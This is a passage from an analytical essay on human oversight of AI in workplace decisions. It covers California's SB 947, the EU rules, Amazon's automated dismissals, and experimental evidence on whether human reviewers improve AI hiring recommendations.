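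The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. The reviewer can therefore veto the output, but the employer can still dismiss the employee on other grounds.

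The rule on corroboration is much weaker. The reviewer may use managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may also use the same data that produced the output. At the parcel depot, the manager could open the sensor log, count six absences and declare the dismissal corroborated. This check would catch a miscount or a mistaken identity, but it would not reveal the first aid. According to Allwork.Space, an earlier draft required the reviewer to investigate independently. Dropping that requirement probably weakened human control more than any other change to the bill.

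An employer that relied primarily on software for a decision must give the employee a separate, plain-language notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. It need not identify the product, the data or the corroborating evidence, although a draft summarised by Mondaq would have required all three. Employees can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Earlier versions of the bill entitled them to a copy of the last 12 months of that data, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

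Legislators also dropped the rules on "deactivation" (closing a platform worker's account), though the word still appears in one clause about the burden of proof, apparently by mistake. The final law's rules on human review protect employees facing discipline or dismissal, but not rejected applicants or self-employed drivers.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | SB 947 |
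|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Provider | Platform | Employer |
| Human must decide on dismissal | No | Yes | Software cannot be the sole basis |
| Reviewer's knowledge | System must make understanding possible | Competence and training | Not specified |
| Reviewer's power | Can override | Authority to override | Employer cannot use an output the reviewer rejects |
| Time | Not mentioned | "Sufficient human resources" | Not mentioned |
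| Independent evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Optional |
| Protection of the reviewer | Not mentioned | Yes | Only a general ban on retaliation |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2026, but most states are late | 1 July 2027 |

### Amazon's letter of 2018

In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices, about a worker dismissed from a warehouse in Baltimore. The Verge, a technology news site, published the letter in April 2019. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically" generated any warnings or terminations for poor quality or productivity, without input from supervisors. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. In response to the article, Amazon said that supervisors could override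 the system.

Both statements can be true, since together they describe a human on the loop. To judge whether the supervisors had control, an auditor would need to know what they saw, how often they intervened and what happened when they did. The figure of 300 doesn't show this, because it counts only the dismissals that went through. The override was real if supervisors stopped another 100, but probably close to a pseudo-option if they stopped only two. Lack of time would be a weak excuse for not reviewing cases, since 300 dismissals in about 13 months is between five and six a week, and spending an hour on each would have taken less than one working day a week for the whole warehouse.

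The three laws would treat these facts differently. Under Article 14, the power to override would count in the system's favour, and nothing in the article forbids the system to generate dismissals. Article 10 applies only to platforms, not to ordinary warehouses. It would otherwise prohibit the practice, because no human being has taken the decision when software issues a dismissal and nobody stops it. If the warehouse were in California, the possibility of an override would not satisfy SB 947. From July 2027, Amazon would need a person to corroborate each warning and dismissal, though that person could use the same productivity data.

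### Objections from employers and unions

Employers' lawyers object to the cost. In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), CDF Labor Law warned clients that SB 947 would add a layer of obligations to existing regulations. The enacted text reduces this burden a little, because an employer that gives the required notice can skip substantially similar notices under most other state laws. Reviewing dismissals is affordable. At $50 an hour, spending an hour on each of 300 dismissals would cost $15,000. Warnings are more numerous, and reviewing 100 a week at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. That is a real expense, but an employer without enough time for these reviews could issue fewer warnings.

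The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. In *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, Fisher Phillips noted that an earlier version of the law drew no line between relying "primarily" on software and relying on it "solely". The final law defines neither word. If a manager spends one minute on the recommendation and one on the personnel file, it is unclear which word applies.

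SB 947 puts the risk of this uncertainty on the employer. Once someone has shown that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will therefore have a person corroborate every dismissal in which software played a part. This is better for workers than a precise definition, which employers could narrowly avoid meeting.

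For workers, the main problem is enforcement. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and earlier versions let workers sue for damages. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) confirms that the final law gives them no such right. The law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $50 and each skipped review counts as one violation, an employer saves money by skipping reviews unless the authorities catch more than one in ten. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier, but only if an official brings a case.

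European unions warn instead that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska. Researchers have questioned the whole approach of keeping a human in the loop, and Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* quotes descriptions of that human as "procedural theater" and a "comforting distraction". This criticism is right about a manager with 2.4 minutes and a sensor log, but it is much weaker against one with half an hour, the first-aid book and nothing to lose by saying no, provided that such managers do catch mistakes.

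### What to build and how to check it

The provider should keep every recommended dismissal pending until a person decides, and make it expire if nobody does. The screen should show the evidence first and the recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a view. Approving and overriding should take the same number of steps. An override should stop every action triggered by the recommendation, including notifying payroll and cancelling entry badges, and the software should not flag the worker again on the same facts.

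The deployer should time a sample of careful reviews and use the result to cap each reviewer's caseload. If a careful review of a dismissal takes 30 minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for them, the cap is 12 dismissals a day. Before approving a dismissal, the reviewer should hear from the worker and consult at least one piece of evidence that the system neither produced nor used. The reviewer's pay and appraisal should not depend on output targets or on how many times they override the system. To keep reviewers from taking the blame for the system's errors, the employer should accept liability for wrongful dismissals and discipline a reviewer only for ignoring the procedure.

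An auditor can start by dividing the reviewers' available minutes by the number of cases. If the result is 2.4 minutes per case, the arrangement fails because reviewers don't have time to examine the evidence. If they do have enough time, the auditor can pick 20 dismissals, check which evidence the reviewer opened, and ask the reviewer to explain each decision without looking at the AI's recommendation. The auditor should also override a fictional worker's dismissal in a test copy of the system and check whether the worker still gets paid. Reviewers are workers too, so their line managers should not see the detailed logs of their work.

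The rule that a human must decide is hard to follow in an emergency. Suppose someone steals a courier's phone at three in the morning and uses her account to get into customers' buildings. Software could lock the account within seconds, but Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict an account, with no exception for emergencies. A large platform can keep somebody on duty overnight. A small one could have the software ask for a password before every new order, which would stop the thief but not the courier, and leave any suspension to a person in the morning. The password would take an honest courier only a few seconds, though a court might still call it a restriction.

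## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

A reviewer with enough time, evidence and authority can correct a wrong recommendation, but may still approve it or overturn a correct one. Human review makes a system safer only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Researchers have tested reviewers in hiring several times, with conflicting results.

### When review adds mistakes

Suppose software judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct ten of these errors and accept the other 90. They also overturn 5 per cent (45) of the 900 correct outputs. The employer ends up with 135 mistakes, compared with 100 without review.

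If reviewers make 45 correct outputs wrong, they have to fix more than 45 of the 100 errors to reduce the total number of mistakes. In general, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and s the share of correct outputs that they make wrong. Review reduces mistakes only if c × e is greater than s × (1 − e). This condition gets harder to meet as the software improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to make wrong.

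| Software's errors in 1,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled, at 5% | Catch rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 38 | 15% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 50 | about 48 | 95% |
| 10 | about 50 | None, since there are only 10 errors to catch |

Automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily, makes reviewers catch fewer of its errors. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, makes them replace more of its correct outputs with wrong ones. The same reviewer can show both, accepting some of the software's errors and rejecting some of its correct outputs.

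Some mistakes also matter more than others. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are recommendations to dismiss someone, and wrongly dismissing a worker is five times as bad as wrongly keeping one. The reviewers stop ten wrongful dismissals, which would do as much harm as wrongly keeping 50 workers, and they wrongly keep only 45. The same review is then barely worth having. Screening applicants seldom has this imbalance, because interviews are limited and a weak applicant who gets one takes a good applicant's place.

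In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), online workers read eight short biographies and picked the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as surgeons rather than physicians. Without help, the workers found 52 to 61 per cent of the right people, depending on the occupation. Two trained models found 78 to 89 per cent on their own, but workers who saw the models' recommendations found only 61 to 75 per cent.

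The results for surgeons show how this happened. The simpler model misjudged 18 out of every 100 biographies. Participants accepted about 15 of these errors and corrected about three, but they also changed about 11 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 26 errors. An employer that had relied on people alone would have done better by giving them either model, but one that added people to a model to make it safer would have done worse. The participants were not recruiters, though, and guessing someone's occupation is much simpler than judging how well they would do a job.

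### Equal candidates and biased advice

Reviewers can also pass on a machine's bias without making a choice that looks wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then chose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Their names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard the choices of anyone who picked him.

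Everyone first chose without AI. In three further rounds, in random order, they saw simulated AI recommendations. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured white candidates at rates the researchers had measured in three real language models, or reversed those rates to favour non-white candidates. The researchers removed careless choices and a batch with faulty recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios.

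| Advice for high-status jobs | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants therefore matched moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar. The evidence on moderate bias is weaker than it appears in the table, because three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice were not statistically significant.

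The University of Washington quotes the lead author, Kyra Wilson, as saying that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept" it. But participants had little chance to notice even the severe bias. If someone picks two of four candidates at random, both will come from the same group a third of the time, so one such recommendation does not prove prejudice. The four men were also equally qualified, which made it reasonable to let the AI break the tie. No single choice was a mistake. The discrimination appears only when the choices are added up, so even a careful reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot detect it.

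Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Among those who called its advice unimportant, severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed choices by only about 4 per cent on average, but severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by about 49 per cent. Apparently, they recognised the bias only when it matched a familiar prejudice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it fits Surati and colleagues' finding, based on what recruiters told them, that people can feel in control while following software closely.

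Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, such as a racial group and high status, and employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took it first were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. An employer should not rely on such a test to protect applicants.

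The participants were not professional recruiters, and they earned the same $8.65 no matter whom they chose. But Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

Treating fair and unfair advice alike does not mean that the professionals obeyed the AI, since they would also have done so if they had ignored all its advice. In an early account of the project, the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, reported that they largely ignored it. The advice must have had some influence, however, because the EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

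### Recruiters at Jobindex

The most encouraging results come from recruiters doing their ordinary work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. For each vacancy, an AI model recommends 100 candidates. The recruiter can check this list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and contacts about 23 people on average. Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

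Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, counting everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they suited the job. To estimate what the AI would have done alone, they took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter had contacted.

| Candidates | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all vacancies | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| AI's top candidates, where the recruiter checked the list | 37,070 | 0.710 |
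| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked it | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – found in the search afterwards | 37,070 | 0.876 |

Recruiters and the AI together were the fairest by gender. If the database held equal numbers of men and women, 100 contacted people would include about 41 women with the AI alone, 45 with recruiters alone and 46 with both. Kaya and Bogers give the gap between recruiters with and without the AI as 0.063 in their text, but the ratios in their table differ by only 0.041.

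The finding that recruiters improved on the AI is fairly reliable because it compares results within the same vacancies. In vacancies where recruiters checked the AI's list, the ratio was 0.710 for the list's top candidates, 0.791 for the people recruiters picked from it, and 0.854 for everyone they contacted.

Whether the AI improved on the recruiters is much less certain. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job looked, so the vacancies where they checked it may differ from those where they didn't. Suppose the database holds equal numbers of men and women. With or without AI, recruiters contact 12 women and eight men for every office job, and four women and 16 men for every workshop job. If office jobs make up 60 per cent of the vacancies where they check the list and 55 per cent of those where they skip it, the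 ratios of women to men contacted are 0.79 and 0.72. Even though the AI changed nothing, it would seem to have made recruiters fairer by more than the 0.041 that Kaya and Bogers found.

The AI's own lists suggest that something like this happened. Their top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. No recruiter had altered these lists, so combining people with AI cannot explain this gap of about 0.03. The gap probably reflects the kinds of job in each group, and it makes up most of the 0.041 difference. Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the list for a random half of vacancies.

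It is also unclear how recruiters improved the ratio when they could not see anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention helps, because the ratio rose from 0.734 among candidates recruiters only viewed to 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers also suspect the AI learned recruiters' habits from a time when names and photos were still visible. If so, recruiters may have done better partly because Jobindex had since removed those details from their screens.

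A higher ratio does not prove that recruiters chose better candidates, and Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. But more balanced lists did not draw fewer positive replies from candidates. The correlation was slightly positive but close to zero.

### Do people slacken when the software is good?

Accurate software gives a reviewer less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this mathematically. As a simplified example, suppose that checking a file always reveals the right answer, but reviewers check only if doing so raises their chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the software is right 75 per cent of the time, checking adds 25 points, so reviewers check every file and are always right. If the software is right 85 per cent of the time, checking adds only 15 points, so reviewers accept every recommendation and are right 85 per cent of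 the time, which means the better software leads to worse decisions.

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelancing website. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, deciding for each whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications were based on an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every case had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others had an AI whose accuracy they knew. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period with feedback.

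| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters clearly spent less time on each application when they had the better of the two imperfect AIs. But the experiment provides little evidence that this made their decisions worse. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

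*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports a much larger effect. The better AI was right about 85 per cent of the time by itself, but recruiters using it were right only 74 per cent of the time. For every 100 recommendations, they must have changed about 11 more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who knew that it was almost never wrong, overruled it in about 15 per cent of cases, each time mistakenly. Lack of effort cannot explain this, because recruiters would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

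The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua is a fellow, has since presented the experiment as foundational research. Collins doubts that a repeat would again find a difference in accuracy between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs. He also points out that the recruiters read different descriptions as well as different percentages. They were told that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some", so nobody can tell whether the wording or the percentages affected them. An employer would be rash to buy less accurate software to keep its recruiters attentive.

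### Managers who overruled a test

Managers in real firms have also overruled good advice. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 per cent longer. This mattered to the companies because they paid for several weeks of training, and half of the employees who left did so within 99 days.

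Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one, and divided the total by the largest number possible in that group of applicants. Suppose a manager has ten green (higher-rated) and ten yellow (lower-rated) applicants for five jobs, and hires four greens and one yellow. She has hired one yellow over six greens, which makes six exceptions. If she had hired five yellows, she would have made 50, the maximum, so her exception rate is 12 per cent. Hiring yellows because there are too few greens to fill the jobs does not count as an exception.

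The average exception rate was 22 per cent. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, whereas they should have hired better people if managers made exceptions only because they knew something the test had missed. At the firms that measured output per hour, there was also no evidence that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, however. If the green applicants turned a manager down, hiring a yellow one was not an exception, although it looks like one in the data. Managers with unattractive workplaces might therefore have both more apparent exceptions and more people leaving. *Discretion in Hiring* also covers only one kind of test for one kind of job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, points out that the study doesn't show that assessments by language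 models are valid, or that managers should always have less discretion.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured improvement differently. Dell’Acqua compared decisions with test results, Hoffman and colleagues looked at how long people stayed in the job, and Kaya and Bogers measured the balance between men and women. Jobindex's recruiters could have made the list fairer by gender but less accurate, and a measure of gender balance would not have shown the loss of accuracy. Their success therefore does not contradict the failures in the other studies.

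The tasks also gave reviewers different opportunities to correct the AI. A Jobindex recruiter who wants to add a woman to a list of 23 people can find one in the database without rejecting any man the AI recommended. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose three people from five, so favouring one group meant turning down someone from the other. Order may matter as well. Jobindex recruiters saw the AI's list first and searched afterwards, and the later search had the best ratio, but they did this only for vacancies where they had chosen to use the list.

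Wilson and colleagues' participants could see each candidate's race, so they could follow a racial pattern in the advice, knowingly or not. Jobindex's recruiters could at most guess a candidate's gender from their career. Hiding gender is a plausible reason for Jobindex's better result, but no study here compared masked and unmasked applications under the same conditions. The bias was also smaller at Jobindex, where a ratio of 0.70 corresponds to about 41 women in 100. In the American experiment, even the moderate bias favoured white candidates for high-status jobs in 74 per cent of recommendations. Participants resisted the severe bias only slightly, although larger bias should be easier to notice, so the size of the bias alone explains little of the difference between the two results.

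Real stakes do not guarantee good review. Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost money by making mistakes, and the managers in *Discretion in Hiring* were filling real jobs, but both groups still overruled good advice. The managers also had extra information from interviews, which counts against the view that independent evidence makes a reviewer reliable. But an impression from an interview is weaker evidence than the first-aid book at the parcel depot, which shows exactly where the sorter was. None of these studies tested whether people correct software when they have a decisive fact that it lacks, so reviewers may do better on dismissals than these results suggest.

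### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports removing bias from the software. Wilson and colleagues' participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally when the advice was neutral, and fairer advice also reduced bias among the European professionals. A provider should therefore never rely on reviewers to filter out a bias it has found in its own tests.

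The Jobindex results also give some support to letting recruiters search beyond the AI's list, though only a randomized trial could show how much this helps. In such a trial, the employer should compare the quality of the people chosen as well as the balance between groups.

None of these studies tested whether it helps if reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly when they had no advice, which suggests that recording a judgment first might help. But they did not go on to see a recommendation about the same candidates, and people might change their minds when they see one.

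An employer can test the review procedure by randomly assigning cases to reviewers who see no score, see the score immediately, or see it only after recording their own judgment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also recommends testing a score that comes with reasons linked to evidence in the application, because unsupported reasons can seem authoritative. The system should log every time a reviewer changes their judgment. If 40 reviewers switch from a wrong judgment to a right one after seeing the score and 15 switch from right to wrong, the score has helped overall.

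Such a trial has to show each group of reviewers about 160 wrong outputs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30 to 45 per cent. If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, each group would have to review about 1,600 ordinary cases, and somebody would still have to find out which outputs were wrong.

The deployer can avoid this difficulty by mixing seeded test cases, which are invented or old cases with a known answer, into the reviewers' normal work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the main risk in hiring as a score that understates an applicant's suitability. To recreate this, the deployer could take the original applications of people who later did well in the job, with their permission, remove their names and attach low scores. It should also seed cases with correct scores, because if every seeded score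 were wrong, reviewers could pass the test by overturning everything.

The closest evidence on seeded cases, which contain planted errors, comes from Dell'Acqua's experiment, where recruiters learned after each of the first 12 applications whether they had been right. Those applications were practice, however, and the experiment did not compare recruiters who had this practice with recruiters who did not. The evidence here does not show that seeded cases keep reviewers alert, but they would at least let the deployer measure the catch rate. One reviewer's result is too uncertain to use in an appraisal. For example, a reviewer who catches nine of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 45 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 26 to 66 per cent. The deployer should pool the results, tell reviewers that such cases exist, and make sure that a planted dismissal can never reach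 payroll.

Override rates are easy to track, but they don't show whether reviewers are correcting errors or introducing them. The reviewers in the opening example overrode 55 of 1,000 outputs (ten errors and 45 correct ones) and left 135 mistakes. Reviewers who overrode 55 errors and nothing else would have the same override rate but leave only 45 mistakes. The deployer therefore has to track later outcomes, as Hoffman and colleagues did by comparing people hired against the software's advice with people hired in line with it. It should also check whether reviewers defer to the software more often for some groups of applicants than for others.

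If reviewers fail these tests, an employer can stop asking them to approve each applicant's score and instead have them read a random sample of applications from below the cutoff. It must still have a person review dismissals, because it owes the worker a hearing even if hearings add mistakes. But it should stop presenting that review as protection against faulty software, and should suspend the software's dismissal recommendations until reviewers can pass the tests when given fewer cases and better evidence.

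## Augmentation and replacement

If human reviewers do not improve on the software's decisions, their employer may wonder why it should keep them. The usual answer is the slogan "augment, do not replace". Augmentation means using AI so that a person does a task better than the person or the AI would alone. Replacement means that AI does a task a person used to do, and nobody exercises judgment over it any more. In HR, the slogan conflates two questions, because AI can replace either the manager who makes a decision or the worker the decision is about.

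Using software to dismiss workers and replacing workers with AI are separate problems. Keeping a human decision-maker would help warehouse pickers whom software might dismiss while their jobs still need doing, but it would do little for insurance clerks whose work has been given to AI, because even a conscientious manager may make them redundant. California passed separate laws on the two problems in September 2026. SB 947 requires a person to corroborate a dismissal that rests mainly on software, regardless of who does the work afterwards. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, SB 928 prohibits replacing California State University's teaching staff with AI, even if a human considered the decision carefully.

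### Does the pair beat both of its members?

An employer can call any recruiter with a chatbot "augmented". To check whether this is accurate, it has to compare how the recruiter alone, the AI alone and the two together perform on the same cases. The pair passes the complementarity test only if it does better than both the recruiter alone and the AI alone on a measure chosen in advance.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a formal version of the test. A person and an AI pass if the final decision is more likely to be correct than either the AI's judgment or the judgment the person made before seeing the AI's.

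If a person never changes a judgment that she and the AI share, working together can change the result only where they disagree. Suppose a recruiter and an AI each judge 1,000 applications. They agree on 800, and 700 of those shared judgments are correct. The AI is right in 120 of the 200 disagreements and the recruiter in the other 80. She then makes the final decisions, and keeps her own view in 60 of the 80 cases where she is right. The total number of correct decisions depends on how often she keeps her view in the 120 cases where she is wrong.

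| Who decides | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 780 |
| AI alone | 820 |
| Both, if she wrongly overrules the AI 50 times | 830 |
| Both, if she wrongly overrules the AI 70 times | 810 |

If the recruiter wrongly overrides the AI 70 times, the two together make fewer correct decisions than the AI would alone. An employer that compared her results only with her own earlier work would still see 30 more correct decisions and call the software a success.

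In this example, the recruiter can add at most 80 correct decisions to the AI's 820, because only in those cases is she right and the AI wrong. If the provider trained the AI on her past decisions, it will tend to make the same mistakes she does, so there will be fewer such cases. Campagner and colleagues found, in seven clinical datasets, that a person and an AI working together could succeed despite automation bias as long as their errors were sufficiently independent. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI much stronger than the person discourages her from correcting it.

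A person working with AI usually does worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, or about five points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for this meta-analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Still, their earlier meta-analysis, done by hand and mostly on older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern.

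According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that earlier work also found that human-AI pairs outperformed their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger than the AI, but did worse than their better member by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If this still holds, each improvement in the AI makes it less likely that adding a person will improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI divided the work instead of both judging the same thing, but they warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

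Few hiring studies compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. In the occupation-matching experiment described earlier, people working with models outperformed people alone but not models alone. At Jobindex, recruiters using AI had the best gender balance of the three, though the AI may not have been the cause. A pair can outperform both people and AI alone on one measure but not on another, so the employer should specify the measure before seeing the results.

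### When AI conducts the interview

AI and people could divide the work, with AI gathering information about applicants and a person judging it. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports two experiments in which the recruitment platform micro1 tried this. Two of the paper's four authors work for micro1. The platform's AI questions an applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, adapts its follow-up questions to the answers, and gives the recruiter a report rating each skill from "not familiar" to "senior".

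In the first experiment, the researchers advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview. They assigned each applicant at random to recruiters who saw the report or to recruiters who did not. Both groups saw the applicant's résumé and a score based on its keywords. A hiring manager who did not know which group had picked whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 per cent passed, compared with 29 per cent of those shortlisted without it.

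The second experiment tested the whole procedure on 34,493 applicants for one junior job. Of the 35 finalists chosen with AI interviews, 19 passed, compared with 12 of the 35 chosen without them.

| | Shortlisted candidates | Gain in pass rate | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same applicants, with or without the report | 140 | 17.5 points | 1 to 34 points |
| Whole procedure, with or without AI interviews | 70 | 20 points | −3 to 43 points |

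The gain in the second experiment could therefore be due to chance. The first experiment is better evidence, but if the recruiters who saw the report happened to be better recruiters, they would have chosen better candidates anyway.

The report seems to help by exposing false claims on résumés. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "not familiar". An outside expert who checked 60 transcripts agreed with the AI on 96 per cent of the skills. The report also helped more with junior jobs, where résumés reveal less. Aka and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Adding the report raised this from 62 to 79 per cent for junior jobs and from 78 to 86 per cent for others.

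None of this shows complementarity, because no shortlist came from the AI alone. If micro1 had invited the applicants with the highest AI ratings, more or fewer of them might have passed. The experiments measured whether candidates impressed a hiring manager, not how well they later did the job.

In an experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants got job offers, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group, and 17 per cent more were still employed after a month. Those hired from the AI group were no less productive, according to the paper's 2026 revision. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews, according to Chicago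 Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

However, the two groups differed in more than who conducted the interview. Recruiters assessed their own interviews in the human group, but in the AI group they assessed interviews they had not conducted. A recruiter may mark an applicant down after an awkward conversation that would look acceptable in a transcript. The firm could separate the two effects by having recruiters assess each other's interviews. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, but the study's size and random assignment still make it the best evidence that AI can do the interviewing. Recruiters still assessed the interviews that the AI conducted, so neither "augmentation" nor "replacement" describes the whole procedure.

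In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in who had found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6 per cent. Both sets of scores together explained no more than the AI's alone, so the recruiters had apparently noticed nothing useful that the AI had missed. But finding a job somewhere is a rough measure of ability, and the AI's scores left 98 per cent of the variation unexplained, which makes them a poor basis for rejecting anyone.

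### Applicants who never finish

About 75 per cent of the people micro1 invited to an AI interview did not complete it. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interviews in the second experiment saved recruiters about 78 hours and took applicants about 4,170, or 53 hours for each hour saved. At the researchers' figure of $55 an hour, the firm saved about $4,300. This exceeds the value of the applicants' time only if that time was worth less than about a dollar an hour.

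Five months later, 21 per cent of the applicants who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not completed it. This suggests that people who finish are looking harder for work, and an employer might therefore welcome the drop-out as a test of motivation. But those who finished may equally have had more time to look. A parent who works evenings may want the job badly and still be unable to find 40 quiet minutes for a first screening. Women were between one and two percentage points more likely than men to drop out.

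In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, by contrast, only 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 78 per cent picked the AI when given a choice. Those applicants had already passed an initial screening and would otherwise have had an interview with a human, whereas micro1 added a long interview to a quick online application. The difference suggests that applicants object more to the extra work than to the AI.

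Avery and colleagues tested this more directly on 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Some only had to confirm their interest, others had a live online interview with a person, and most had to record answers to set questions without an interviewer.

| Next step | Applicants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Confirm interest | 85% |
| Live interview with a person | 68% |
| Recorded answers | 40% |

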